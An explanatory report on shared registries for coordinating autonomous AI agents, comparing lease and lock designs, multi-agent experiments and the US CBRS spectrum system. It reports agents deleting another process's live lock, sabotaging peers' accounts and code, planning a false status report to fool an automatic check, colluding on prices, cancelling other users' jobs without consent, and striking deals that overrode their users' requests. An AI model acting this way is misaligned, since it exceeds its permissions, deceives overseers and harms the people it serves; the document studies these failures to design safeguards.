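# Central registries for coordinating many autonomous AI agents on shared resources

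## What is a deconfliction registry?

A deconfliction registry is a shared record that independent actors must consult before they use a common resource, so that their uses do not clash. Such registries already coordinate radios and drones, and simpler ones coordinate AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to act over many steps on behalf of a person or organisation.

In the simplest case, agents A and B open the same settings file at the same moment. A changes line 3 and saves. B then changes line 30 in its own copy, which still has the old line 3, and saves the whole file, erasing A's edit. Neither agent sees an error message, and both report success. Programmers call this a lost update. The web standard on conditional requests that Fielding edited lets a client prevent it by attaching a condition to a write, which the server tests before it changes anything. This is a common hazard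 for AI agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a manual for running several copies of the company's coding agent together, warns that two of them editing one file will overwrite each other's work, and recommends giving each a different set of files.

Unlike that advice, a record of claims helps even when nobody can divide the files beforehand. Before agent A edits the settings file, it enters its name, the file and an end time in the record. Agent B checks the record, sees the entry and does something else for a while. When A finishes, it removes the entry. B then opens the file, which already contains the new line 3, and adds its own change. Both edits survive, although B has to wait.

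### The terms

The settings file is a shared resource, meaning anything that several agents use and can spoil for one another. Other examples are a radio channel, a stretch of airspace and a compute budget. Interference is the harm that one actor's use of a resource does to another's. Agents can share a resource without interfering, and *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents find a resource already occupied, provides a usable test for telling the two apart. If a resource has capacity C, and two tasks need amounts a and b, they conflict when a + b > C. If the resource has no meaningful quantity, as with a lock or a network port, they conflict when the two uses cannot coexist. The occupation must also cause the problem, so the newcomer's task has to succeed when the resource is free, fail or slow down while the other task holds it, and recover after the release.

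A claim is a request to use part of a resource, together with the facts reported in support of it. A grant is the registry's permission. An agent that crashes never gives back an open-ended grant, so most registries issue leases, which expire unless the holder renews them. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that confers "specified rights over property for a limited period of time". The paper describes a server whose client computers kept local copies of its files. While a client held a lease on a file, nobody could alter that file without the client's consent. If the client crashed or dropped off the network, the server waited for the lease to expire and then allowed the change.

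Gray and Cheriton calculated how many messages lease renewal requires. Suppose N clients each read a file R times a second. If every read requires a check with the server, the server handles 2NR messages a second, a request and a reply for each read. With a lease that lasts t seconds, one check covers 1 + Rt reads, and the load falls to 2NR / (1 + Rt). At the rate they measured, 0.864 reads a second, a ten-second lease cuts traffic to about a tenth. Longer leases reduced traffic only slightly more and kept everyone waiting longer after a crash.

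In many registries the holder renews by heartbeat, a periodic message that also brings back word of whether it may continue.

The last term is principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which describes a protocol for agents with different owners, explains that the number of principals changes the problem. If one company owns all the agents, it can decide any dispute between them. If Alice owns one agent and Bob the other, nobody has authority over both, and neither owner has much reason to assume that the other's agent follows the same policies.

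### Four jobs

A registry has to identify the actor, record its claim, decide on the claim, and enforce the decision. A failure in any one of these jobs can undo the other three.

A registry has to identify its participants because each grant belongs to one of them. MPAC's coordinator, the program that keeps its record, rejects every message from a participant that has not first introduced itself, and in stricter settings the introduction must include a credential. *LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry of leases for agents with wide powers on a single machine. The early version accepted a task's name as proof of ownership, so an agent that quoted another task's name could destroy that task's work. The next version checked the task and its principal together and refused the same request.

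One file can go by several names, and a registry that treated each name as a separate file would miss conflicts between claims. LeaseGuard therefore translates each name into a single canonical one before it looks anything up, and refuses requests it cannot translate. A registry can also miss conflicts if it records only what agents intend to change. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces a case on a live computing cluster where a faulty update had left three services running a bad software image. A repair agent listed the services it had to fix. At 4.5 seconds a release agent read the image of one of them, and at 6.1 seconds it created a trial copy of that service from what it had read. At 8.2 seconds the repair agent fixed the three services on its list, which it had made before the trial copy existed. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the bad image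 and was awaiting live traffic. Because the agents never changed the same object, a registry that recorded only planned changes would have granted both requests. To detect the conflict, it would also have needed to record what each agent was relying on.

The decision can follow any rule, such as first come, first served, priority for urgent work, or permission for both if the uses can coexist. Whatever the rule, the registry has to check the resource and record the new entry in one indivisible step. Otherwise two agents that ask at the same instant will both find the resource free. Anthropic's agent teams software addresses this problem on its shared task list by locking the file while an agent claims a task.

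### Advice or control

A registry is either advisory or binding, depending on whether it does the fourth job, enforcing the decision. An advisory registry shows actors who holds what and relies on them to comply, while a binding registry blocks any actor without a grant from using the resource.

Google made the locks in Chubby, its internal lock service, advisory. As Burrows (2006) describes in *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, a program can open a file without holding its lock, even when another program holds it. Chubby's locks often protected resources run by other services, and enforcing the locks would have meant rebuilding those services. Engineers also sometimes had to open locked files to find a fault. Burrows thought enforcement would add little protection, since a buggy or malicious program had many other ways to corrupt data. This design is sensible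 in a company whose programmers write code that requests the lock before it acts.

AI agents are less dependable clients. In 54.5% of the ClashBench runs where the existing task held an explicit lock or lease, the agent completed its own task while the existing one broke. The figure for all kinds of conflict was 44.5%, so a visible marker of ownership gave no evident protection. In one run, the version-control program Git reported that another process held its lock file. The agent wrote "Let me clear the lock file and try again", deleted the live lock and went ahead. The agents in the benchmark had enough privileges to do this, as coding agents often do.

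LeaseGuard puts a small program, or gate, between the agent and its tools. For each proposed action, the gate looks up who holds the resource and checks whether the holder is still healthy, then admits the action, limits it, offers an alternative or refuses. Zhu and colleagues tested it on 60 conflict scenarios with two small language models. When the only safeguard was a written instruction to preserve existing work, agents destroyed somebody else's running task in 73.3% of cases. With the gate they never did, but the design nearly guarantees this, because a gate that checks every action can stop the harmful ones. The agents' success at their own tasks is more informative. They still finished 91.7% of them with the gate, compared with 95.0% under the instruction, mostly by using an alternative the gate had offered.

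The same experiment tested two cruder safeguards. A lock that admitted one request at a time made no difference, because it put the requests in order without recording an owner. A list of forbidden operations protected every existing task, but the agents then completed only 15% of their own tasks with one model and 6.7% with the other. LeaseGuard governs only the actions that pass through it, so an agent with direct access to the command line can bypass it.

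The resource itself can enforce locks while the registry only keeps records. Advisory locks work badly when a program sends a write and crashes, another program acquires the lock, and the old write then arrives. For this case, Chubby offers a sequencer, a short string with the lock's name, its mode and a number that rises each time the lock passes from free to held. The lock holder attaches the sequencer to every request, and the file server rejects requests whose number is out of date.

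Both kinds of registry differ from a directory of agents, which lists which agents exist, what they can do and how to reach them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one scheme's directory entries, called Agent Cards, as structured data on an agent's capabilities, network addresses and provenance, all of it self-reported. In the lost-edit case, A and B could have had flawless directory entries and still overwritten each other's work, because no entry mentions the settings file or the time of the edits.

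### Where the record lives

The simplest arrangement is one central database, whose record is authoritative. That record can be copied across several machines, and Chubby, Google's lock service, usually keeps copies on five. In a federated registry, several operators each run a database, follow common rules and exchange records so that their databases act as one. Rival drone operators can reconcile their flight plans this way. The remaining option is to have no registry and let the agents negotiate directly.

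Negotiation can be enough for two agents. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) gave two agents joint control of the diesel generators and batteries on a simulated power grid. One wanted low costs and the other wanted full reserves. Across 20 trials, the average settlements were similar whether the agents bargained directly, went through a mediating agent or submitted their proposals to a fixed formula. In the one trial that the paper follows round by round, direct bargaining took 5 rounds and mediation took 9. The formula had produced no agreement after 10 rounds, so its last weighted average became the default. But a thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and before negotiating, each agent would have to find out which of the other 999 wanted the same resource.

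### When to check

A registry can check for conflicts either before agents start work or when they try to record it. In the first case, agents reserve what they need in advance, as A did with the settings file. In the second, they work without reserving anything, and the registry checks for conflicts only when they try to record the result. This second method is called check at commit, or optimistic concurrency, because it relies on the expectation that most work will not conflict.

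Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, built the second method for coding agents that share one workspace. Every file has a version number, which goes up by one with each accepted write. The system records the version of each file an agent reads, and accepts the agent's write only if none of those files has changed since. Otherwise, it rejects the write and sends back the current content of the target file, with a list of what else has changed. The rejected agent also gets a short reservation on the file, to prevent two agents from repeatedly invalidating each other's work. On a coding benchmark of 16 software projects, a team using Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a shared workspace passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests, compared with 63.8% for a team whose members worked in separate copies and merged them at the end. The shared workspace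 also beat separate copies with two other models, but with both of those models a single agent had a better average than either team.

Both methods slow agents down when they need the same resources. A database transaction lasts milliseconds, but an agent may hold its reservations for minutes while it thinks, and other agents have to wait. Lyu and colleagues tested ten workloads chosen for heavy contention. Under reservation, agents deadlocked, each waiting for another, an average of 0.81 times per trial, and the team was only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after another. Under check at commit, the system discarded an agent's work and restarted it an average of 0.95 times per trial. This was slower than working one after another and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process and customers pay for. With no coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly.

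CoAgent lets agents proceed, notifies an agent when something it relied on has changed, and leaves the agent to repair the affected steps. This was 1.4 times as fast as having agents take turns, and used 1.15 times the tokens. The method depends on agents judging each notice correctly and on their actions being reversible. Emails and payments can't be reversed, so CoAgent makes agents take turns for those. The same reasoning favours reserving airspace in advance, because it is too late to check for conflicts after a flight.

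A registry can also check for conflicts at both moments. In a demonstration of MPAC, Alice's agent planned to fix a security bug in two login files, and Bob's agent planned to tidy up the same two files and one more. Both declared their plans, and the coordinator reported the overlap before either had edited anything. The agents were asked separately which change should go first, and both chose the security fix. Bob's agent later tried to commit changes based on the original files. The coordinator compared digital fingerprints of the files, found that Bob's agent had used outdated versions, and refused the commit. Bob's agent then redid its work on top of the security fix.

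That run went smoothly because both agents described their work truthfully. If Bob's agent had called its tidying an urgent repair, Alice's agent would have had little other information to go on, and Qian and colleagues warn that agents of different principals may have reasons to misreport. There are therefore two separate questions about any registry: whether its design prevents interference when every report is true, and whether it still does so when an agent or its owner can get more of the resource by lying.

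## What do AI agents collide over when nothing coordinates them?

AI agents interfere with one another even when none of them lies. Two studies with ties to Anthropic measured how badly they interfere. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments in which copies of Claude models shared queues, code and servers. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares the results of giving several users an agent each with those of having a single agent serve everyone.

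### Capacity and names

In one Anthropic experiment, agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about 20,500 requests for each job accepted. Anthropic gives no average across runs, so this may be an extreme case. Still, the cause is ordinary. Asking more often gets an agent ahead only until the others do the same, as they did here.

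Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes a similar rush in Minecraft, a building and survival game. Fifty agents running an OpenAI model started in one place with the goal of building a thriving civilization. Within 90 seconds they had cut down almost every tree in reach. Food ran short later in the three-hour run, and the agents set up something close to a registry without being asked. One agent kept a list of who was hungry and approved withdrawals from named chests, and the colony's written plan required agents to log what they took so that nobody claimed the same food twice.

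Agents also collide over names. When Anthropic started 30 copies of one model at the same time and asked them to build a game together, 18 created a branch, a separate line of work in Git, called "mvp-game-loop". If they had picked at random from as few as 30 plausible names, three or four would typically have shared the most popular one. The duplicate name is easy to fix, but the 18 agents had probably all decided to write the same part of the game, which is a larger waste.

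Anthropic then ran the game project with groups of 10 to 80 agents for 12 hours and counted how many pull requests, or proposed code changes, the agents merged into the main version. As the groups grew, the merged share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 group opened 980, but both merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Groups running Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview or Sonnet 5 merged most of their pull requests, even at 80 agents. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did this by almost never editing each other's files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents edited shared files and still merged most of their changes.

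Collisions matter much less when the work divides cleanly. In another experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and found 266, while agents working separately on assigned parts of the code found 21. These totals overstate the group's advantage, because the group used four times as many tokens and found about half of its flaws outside the assigned parts. Within those parts, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, and an agent that missed a flaw did not harm any other agent's search.

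### Three agents, one server

In the experiments so far, some arrangement would usually have suited every agent, but Anthropic also tested a case where none would. It gave three copies of a model the same Python program, running on a shared server, and told one to rewrite it in Rust, another in Go and another in TypeScript. The agents started out unaware of each other. Anthropic ran this four-hour test 120 times with each of six models.

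Whichever model they ran, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's programs, and planted harmful code under another agent's name. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program falsely identify itself as the TypeScript version in a status report, so that the TypeScript agent's automatic check would leave it running. A registry that relies only on the parties' own reports for a resource's state is open to the same trick.

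Anthropic sorted the runs into four groups by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on a way to stop. The rest never settled. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unsettled. Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions* quotes a Business Insider report that about 60% of the runs with these two models were settled by force. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some runs an agent had locked the others out before it relented.

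In many truces the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs they instead compared the speed of the three versions and let the winner keep the project. The Rust agent proposed this after working out that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents conceded. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) points out that this deal between agents denied two of the three users what they had asked for. A high truce rate is therefore weak evidence that the users were well served.

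According to the same commentary, the researchers created the conflict deliberately and gave the agents administrator rights. The test shows what can happen when agents have incompatible instructions, but not how often agents will be given such instructions. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the test, but doesn't describe the case.

### Prices

Agents can also do harm by avoiding a collision. In a pricing game, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods they all bought at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand game, in which buyers go to the cheapest seller and competition should push the price down to cost. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public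 listings.

Anthropic describes the result as collusion, which implies that prices stayed above cost. Equal prices alone would not prove collusion, because full competition would also equalise them, at cost. The public listing is a concern for registries, because a record that shows every participant what the others have claimed can serve as a signalling channel. This matters most where the registry charges for its grants.

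### One agent each, or one for everyone

Most users' requests are easier to reconcile than a request for Rust and a request for Go. Paliskara and colleagues wrote 77 scenarios in which each user wants something reasonable, the resource cannot meet every request, and a sensible compromise exists. They usually ran each scenario 20 times under each arrangement.

In one scenario, four researchers' AI agents have jobs waiting to run overnight. The jobs need 288 million tokens, but the shared budget is only 100 million. Nadia's 40 tests need 72 million and will inform Monday's decision on whether to launch a product. Rosa's job needs 90 million, and she says it can wait until Friday. Each agent receives only its own user's request, but it can message the others and see every job on a dashboard. A good plan would run Nadia's tests and postpone Rosa's job.

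The table compares one agent that received every request with teams whose members could message each other. The two percentages in each cell are for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Queue for merging code | Value merged before the deadline, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
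| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |

The fourth environment involved arranging a food order, restaurant reservation or trip for a group in which one user had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent honoured that request about twice as often as the teams did.

With the compute budget, larger teams did worse partly because a smaller share of their agents did anything. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. Teams also spent tokens on jobs that never finished. The agents shared a dashboard that listed each job's owner, status and spending, but they had no one to decide which jobs to drop.

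Paliskara and colleagues added a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. The Claude teams then scored higher at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points, even when the lead could only give advice. Teams whose leads were told to rank jobs strictly by value beat the single agent in groups of four and eight. Part of that advantage may come from the wording of the instructions, because every lead was told to put tokens where they would do the most good, whereas the single agent was told only to do its best for everyone.

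A lead does not help with every kind of work. In Anthropic's game project, making one agent the CEO hardly changed the results. *The Agents Called a Truce* attributes this to the CEO title carrying no real powers, but the advisory leads had no special powers over the jobs either, and they helped. A likelier explanation is that dividing a budget requires one ranking, while building a game requires thousands of decisions that depend on each other.

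The compute software also let any agent cancel any job. Agents running GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. In a team with no way to set priorities, taking over someone else's job was one way to free tokens for more valuable work. A registry that only protected ownership could therefore lower scores.

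The merge queue had a similar problem and a simpler remedy. Four users each wanted a bug fix merged before a release, but there were too few test machines to check all four in time. The single agent almost always merged the more valuable fix first, while the teams did so for only 19% to 49% of pairs. When the researchers told every agent the release manager's priorities and had a lead drop the last fix, teams reached 97% of the best possible value, though each scenario was run only five times. Opus 5 teams did about as well with the priorities alone.

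Urgent patients called the clinic when its calendar was already full, and an agent could fit one in only by moving a routine appointment. Many agents instead offered a later date or a place on the waiting list. Teams often failed even though an agent had the information it needed. When a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent had all of them by the end in 80% of the cases the team missed. Telling agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on what other callers had said, and book before ending the call raised success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5.

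The clinic also produced the study's best evidence for a shared record. For four of the five models, teams without a message channel did at least as well as teams with one. With Opus 5, teams without a channel succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams with one. The agents without a channel could still read the calendar and the patients' notes. In the compute budget task, which had no such notes, teams without a channel achieved only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

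Conversation can also lose facts that a record would keep. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts shared by all four agents favoured the wrong option, while individual agents held the facts that pointed to the right one. With most models, groups chose correctly in 17% to 36% of 400 runs, and with Mythos 5 they did so in about 85%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

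The group orders failed at a more mechanical step. The agent that placed the order had been sent the special request in 94% to 99% of runs, but had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73.1% of these reruns honoured the request, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the block. With Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3% and 30.3%. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference.

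The simulations use artificial users and deliberately scarce resources, so the losses may not carry over to real offices and clinics. Other researchers can test their own agents on 74 of the scenarios, released as MAMUBench. One pass with a team of Opus 5 agents processes about 3.4 billion tokens.

### How agents differ from radios and drones

Starting another AI agent takes only computing time, whereas adding another radio or drone means buying one. Sixteen agents in a queue may therefore represent sixteen people or one person who started sixteen copies. If a registry gives each agent an equal share, whoever starts the most agents gets the most of the resource.

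Copies also tend to choose alike. Besides the 18 identical branch names, Anthropic saw more than half of one group build one of the same two kinds of program when asked for "something impressive". In repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner but both lose if both do it, the agents all betrayed each other at the same moment. Many systems for sharing a channel tell devices that collide to retry after a random wait. This works because the waits differ, but agents that choose a wait by reasoning may all choose the same one. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and come from different companies.

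Bad behaviour may spread in the same way. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security test and found ways to leave each other messages. One reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were doing so. The agents that found the messages had probably begun to misbehave already, but Anderson warns that something in a shared environment could trigger the same failure in every agent that encounters it. A registry is a shared environment that every participant has to read, so a harmful entry could reach all of them.

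Agents act so quickly that a supervisor has little time to step in. In the Minecraft colony, the trees were gone within two minutes. A registry for agents therefore has to be running, with its limits in force, before they start.

Perhaps the hardest difference from radio is that the boundaries of what agents share are difficult to write down. A radio operator can describe a claim by frequency, place and time. The three agents on Anthropic's server could have claimed separate files and still been in conflict, because they were fighting over the language of the whole program. In the group orders, everything one user added left less money for the others. Jobs sharing the compute budget could also interfere indirectly. When together they exceeded the rate limit, the scheduler threw away half-finished output and charged for producing it again, so two jobs could waste tokens that belonged to a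 third.

### Which collisions could a registry cure?

A registry could probably stop the flood of job requests by giving each job a place in line and telling the agent when to check back, so that asking again gained nothing. It would also need to limit how often each principal may ask, or the agents might flood the registry instead. Duplicate names are even easier to prevent, provided the registry assigns the names. If it only rejected the 17 later requests, many of those agents might pick the same second choice. To stop 18 agents from writing the same code, the registry would have to record tasks as well as names, as the task databases in some agent teams do.

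A registry could also prevent the failures in which an agent acts on old information or on somebody else's property. Blocking checkout until an agent has read its messages is a form of check at commit, and an ownership test would stop one user's agent from cancelling another's job. But to manage the compute budget, the registry would also need a rule for whose work to drop, and users or their agents would have to supply the facts for that decision.

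In the experiment those facts were reported honestly. Rosa volunteered that the job could wait, and lost a night's computing as a result. A real person in Rosa's position who saw this happen every week might start calling the job urgent. Agents can also give a registry false information without a motive. In the group orders, agents made at least one unfounded claim about a person in 58% of Opus 5 team runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 team runs. A Claude model identified these claims, and the researchers had not checked its judgments against those of humans.

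Agents may not catch such errors in one another's reports, either. Anthropic had an agent make decisions using reports from four scouts, without warning it that one of them lied at a fixed rate. Because the reports overlapped, the agent could have found the liar by comparing them. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models dropped to 62%.

The clinic's agents had a shared calendar, shared notes and, often, all the facts they needed, but they still did not move the routine appointment. Giving them a clear instruction changed this, whereas a better record would not have.

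No registry could reconcile the three rewrites of one program. If each agent had to declare its target language before it began, the registry could detect the conflict within seconds and prevent hours of sabotage, provided it also controlled access to the server. But it could not determine which language the program should be in. The choice would depend on which agent happened to start first under a first-come, first-served rule, or on which agent chose the test in a contest. The registry should hold all three claims, refer the choice to the users, and keep their agents off the server until the users decide.

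## How does a spectrum access system stop radios from interfering?

A spectrum access system is a database that sets which frequencies radios may use, where, and at what power. In the United States, base stations in the Citizens Broadband Radio Service, a band between 3550 and 3700 megahertz (MHz), need permission from such a system before they transmit. The stations' owners range from a small Texas school district to the Marine Corps, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *CBRS in 2026* (2026). The band is a useful precedent for AI agents because its registry is binding and its participants act for many different principals.

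### Three tiers

Navy radars use the band only in some places and at some times. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Citizens Broadband Radio Service* (2015) lets others use it where and when the radars don't, and ranks users in three tiers.

Incumbents, mainly naval radars and satellite earth stations (ground antennas that receive faint signals from orbit), have first priority. Priority licensees come next. They buy ten-year licences at auction, each covering 10 MHz in one county, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US radio regulator, issues at most seven per county. General users have the lowest priority. They don't need a priority licence and may use any part of the band that the higher tiers leave free. The spectrum is free for them, but the company that runs the database may charge a fee.

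A priority licence protects only the transmitters that its holder is running. The system draws a contour around each one, at the distance where its signal becomes weak, and lets general users transmit on the channel everywhere else. If a transmitter stays out of contact for seven days, the system removes its contour until it reconnects. A company therefore can't shut others out of a county by buying a licence and leaving it idle.

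Many of the limits apply to the combined signal of many radios. Around a satellite earth station, for example, the combined signal from all transmitters on its channel within 150 kilometres must stay below a fixed level. Each operator knows only about its own transmitters, so none can tell whether the total is too high. This is the strongest reason for a shared record in this band.

### One radio, step by step

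Suppose a rural broadband company puts an outdoor transmitter on a tower near the coast. The transmitter belongs to the higher-power category, which may radiate up to about 50 watts in each 10 MHz, compared with 1 watt for the lower-power category.

The radio first registers by sending its position, accurate to 50 metres horizontally and 3 metres vertically, its antenna's height and direction, its serial number, and an FCC number that identifies the model. A certified installer must sign the details for a radio of this kind. The system checks the FCC number against a list of approved equipment and sends back an identifier for the radio. The rules require everything the radio reports to be "true, complete, correct, and made in good faith". This matters because later calculations use these reports, and false entries had already caused problems in an earlier set of databases for unused television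 channels.

The radio can then send a spectrum inquiry, an optional request for the frequencies available at its location. Google Cloud's *Citizens Broadband Radio Service Device overview*, part of the manual for Google's system, describes the reply as a list of frequencies with details that help the radio choose. If the radio requests a range that covers two channels, and one allows half as much power as the other, the lower limit applies to the whole range.

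The radio then requests a grant for a particular frequency range and power. If the system approves, it reserves that range, but the radio can't transmit until it sends a heartbeat for the grant and receives a positive reply. The system may instead reply that it has suspended the grant, in which case the radio must wait, or terminated it, in which case the radio must request another.

The two steps are separate because a reservation and a permission need to last for different lengths of time. The company wants to keep its channel for months, but a ship may arrive at any moment. The system may also need a few minutes after issuing a new grant to calculate how much interference the radio will cause, and it answers heartbeats with a suspension until it has finished.

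According to Google Cloud's *Spectrum Access System*, the radio starts every exchange, so the system can tell it to stop transmitting only when replying to its next heartbeat. Google Cloud therefore asks radios that are near a radar protection area and use the lower 100 MHz of the band to send a heartbeat every 60 seconds, and each positive reply permits transmission for only 4 minutes. A radio far from any such area sends a heartbeat every 30 minutes and may transmit for 6 hours after each positive reply.

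These figures closely fit the legal deadline of 300 seconds. Suppose a sensor reports a radar at noon. A radio with a working connection sends its next heartbeat within a minute, receives notice of the suspension and has 60 seconds to stop. If the connection failed just before noon, no message can reach the radio, but its permission runs out by 12:04. Nokia's *CBSD heartbeat parameters*, a manual page for one of its devices, describes a further 60-second allowance for shutting down, so the radio is silent by 12:05, exactly at the deadline.

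| What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|
| A radio's registered details change | It must report the change within 60 seconds |
| The system tells a radio to stop, change frequency or lower its power | The radio must comply within 60 seconds |
| A phone or other user device gets an instruction from its base station | The device must comply within 10 seconds |
| A sensor reports radar | The system must confirm within 300 seconds that affected radios have stopped or moved |

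When an operator no longer needs a channel, its radio relinquishes the grant and the system frees that frequency range. But Google Cloud encourages operators to keep their grants for a long time, because new grants may start with less power and a higher risk of suspension. This advice makes sense for each operator, but it discourages them from giving back channels they don't need. A registry for AI agents could easily create the same incentive if it gave agents that released a resource and later returned worse terms than agents that kept it.

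### Making way for radar

Private companies run the sensors that listen for radar along the coast. The rules forbid connecting these sensors to military databases, and neither the sensors nor the access systems may keep more operational information about ships' locations than they need to operate. The navy therefore gets protection without filing a claim, which is unusual for a registry.

Each night, the system ranks the grants on each channel by how much interference they would cause inside a protection area, and puts the worst ones on a move list. When a sensor detects a radar, the system activates the surrounding protection area on the channels concerned and stops only the grants on the move list.

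To see how the ranking works, suppose a radar can tolerate 8 units of interference, and four radios would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 6 units. The first three contribute 7 in total, which is acceptable. Adding the fourth would bring the total to 13, so the system lists it for suspension and leaves the others alone. Now suppose a fifth radio arrives that would contribute 2 units. The three weakest radios now contribute 5 in total, and the 4-unit radio would bring that to 9, so the system lists it for suspension too, even though its owner has changed nothing.

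The number of radios the system can fit within the interference limit affects many people, since 52% of the US population lives in coastal watershed counties, according to a figure quoted by NIST, the US standards institute. A turning radar antenna picks up different radios in different directions, and a simple method calculates each direction separately. In *3.5 GHz Federal Incumbent Protection Algorithms*, Souryal, Nguyen and LaSorte (2018) instead fitted transmissions within the limit for all directions jointly, and found that 7% to 40% fewer commercial transmissions had to make way for the radar.

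A new grant near a protection area spends its first day on the move list, no matter how little interference it would cause. The nightly calculation has not yet included it, and the standards do not let the system reserve any of a radar's interference tolerance for new grants. If a radar is active that day, the new radio has to wait.

### Sharing an interference limit

The systems can lower a radio's power instead of switching it off when they are protecting other users, which are satellite earth stations, priority licensees and the radar sensors themselves. Strong signals from a nearby transmitter would prevent a sensor from detecting a ship.

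Suppose an earth station can tolerate 12 units of interference, and three radios would cause 2, 5 and 8 units at the power they have requested. The total would be 15, so at least one radio must use less power. Equal shares would be 4 units each, but the first radio needs only 2, which leaves 10 for the other two, or 5 each. The second radio can then use the full power it requested, and the third must reduce its interference from 8 units to 5. Interference at the station is proportional to the power transmitted, so the third radio may use 62.5% of the power it requested, a cut of about 2 decibels.

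Engineers call this max-min fairness: no radio can have more power unless another with the same amount or less gives some up. Cutting every radio's power by a fifth would also have met the limit, with shares of 1.6, 4 and 6.4, but it would have taken power from the two smaller users to leave more for the largest.

The published rule for this calculation, R2-SGN-16, sets out an "iterative allocation process". Google Cloud says the process adjusts the power of grants equitably. The example illustrates that principle but doesn't follow the rule's exact steps. A real radio may count towards the limits at several protected sites at once, and its power has to satisfy the strictest of them.

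A new radio takes power from radios already on the air. If a fourth radio that would cause 3 units joins the three above, the shares become 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.5. The second radio, which had its full 5 units the day before, loses 30% of its power. If the new radio later leaves, neither of the two larger radios gets its power back automatically, because the nightly calculation can lower a grant's power but never raises it. The operator has to request a stronger grant.

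The system also allots shares by radio, regardless of owner, so a company with ten transmitters near the station gets up to ten shares. Only the price of the equipment limits how many shares a company can get this way.

### The nightly exchange

The FCC has authorised six companies to run spectrum access systems, and they compete for customers. Each one registers its own customers' radios, but the interference limits apply to everyone's. Once a day, therefore, all the administrators pool their records and repeat the calculations from the same data. The Wireless Innovation Forum's *Coordinated Periodic Activities Policy* (2018), a standard from the industry group that writes the technical rules, sets out the sequence:

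1. At an agreed time, each administrator makes a complete copy of its records, with every active grant and every radio that holds one.
2. The administrators download each other's copies and update their data from the FCC's databases.
3. Each one looks for grants that must end. These include the grants of any radio that has obtained approval from two administrators at once, and grants inside zones where nobody may transmit on that frequency.
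4. Each one shares out the interference limits and recalculates the move lists, independently but by common methods.
5. At a second agreed time, the administrators apply the results. A radio that must use less power learns at its next heartbeat that its grant has ended, and receives the figures for a weaker one.
6. At least 300 seconds later, they may authorise new grants again.

No administrator is in charge of the others. They can reach the same answer because they start from the same records and apply the same rules, but this works only if each of them does the calculation correctly.

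The exchange runs from 7 to 10 a.m. UTC, which is night-time across the mainland United States. Radios with grants keep sending heartbeats, but nobody can obtain a new grant. If an administrator approved a radio at 7:30, the radio would be missing from the copies that competing administrators had already downloaded, and they would give its share of the limit to somebody else. The extra 300 seconds at the end presumably give the weaker grants time to take effect before new radios start transmitting.

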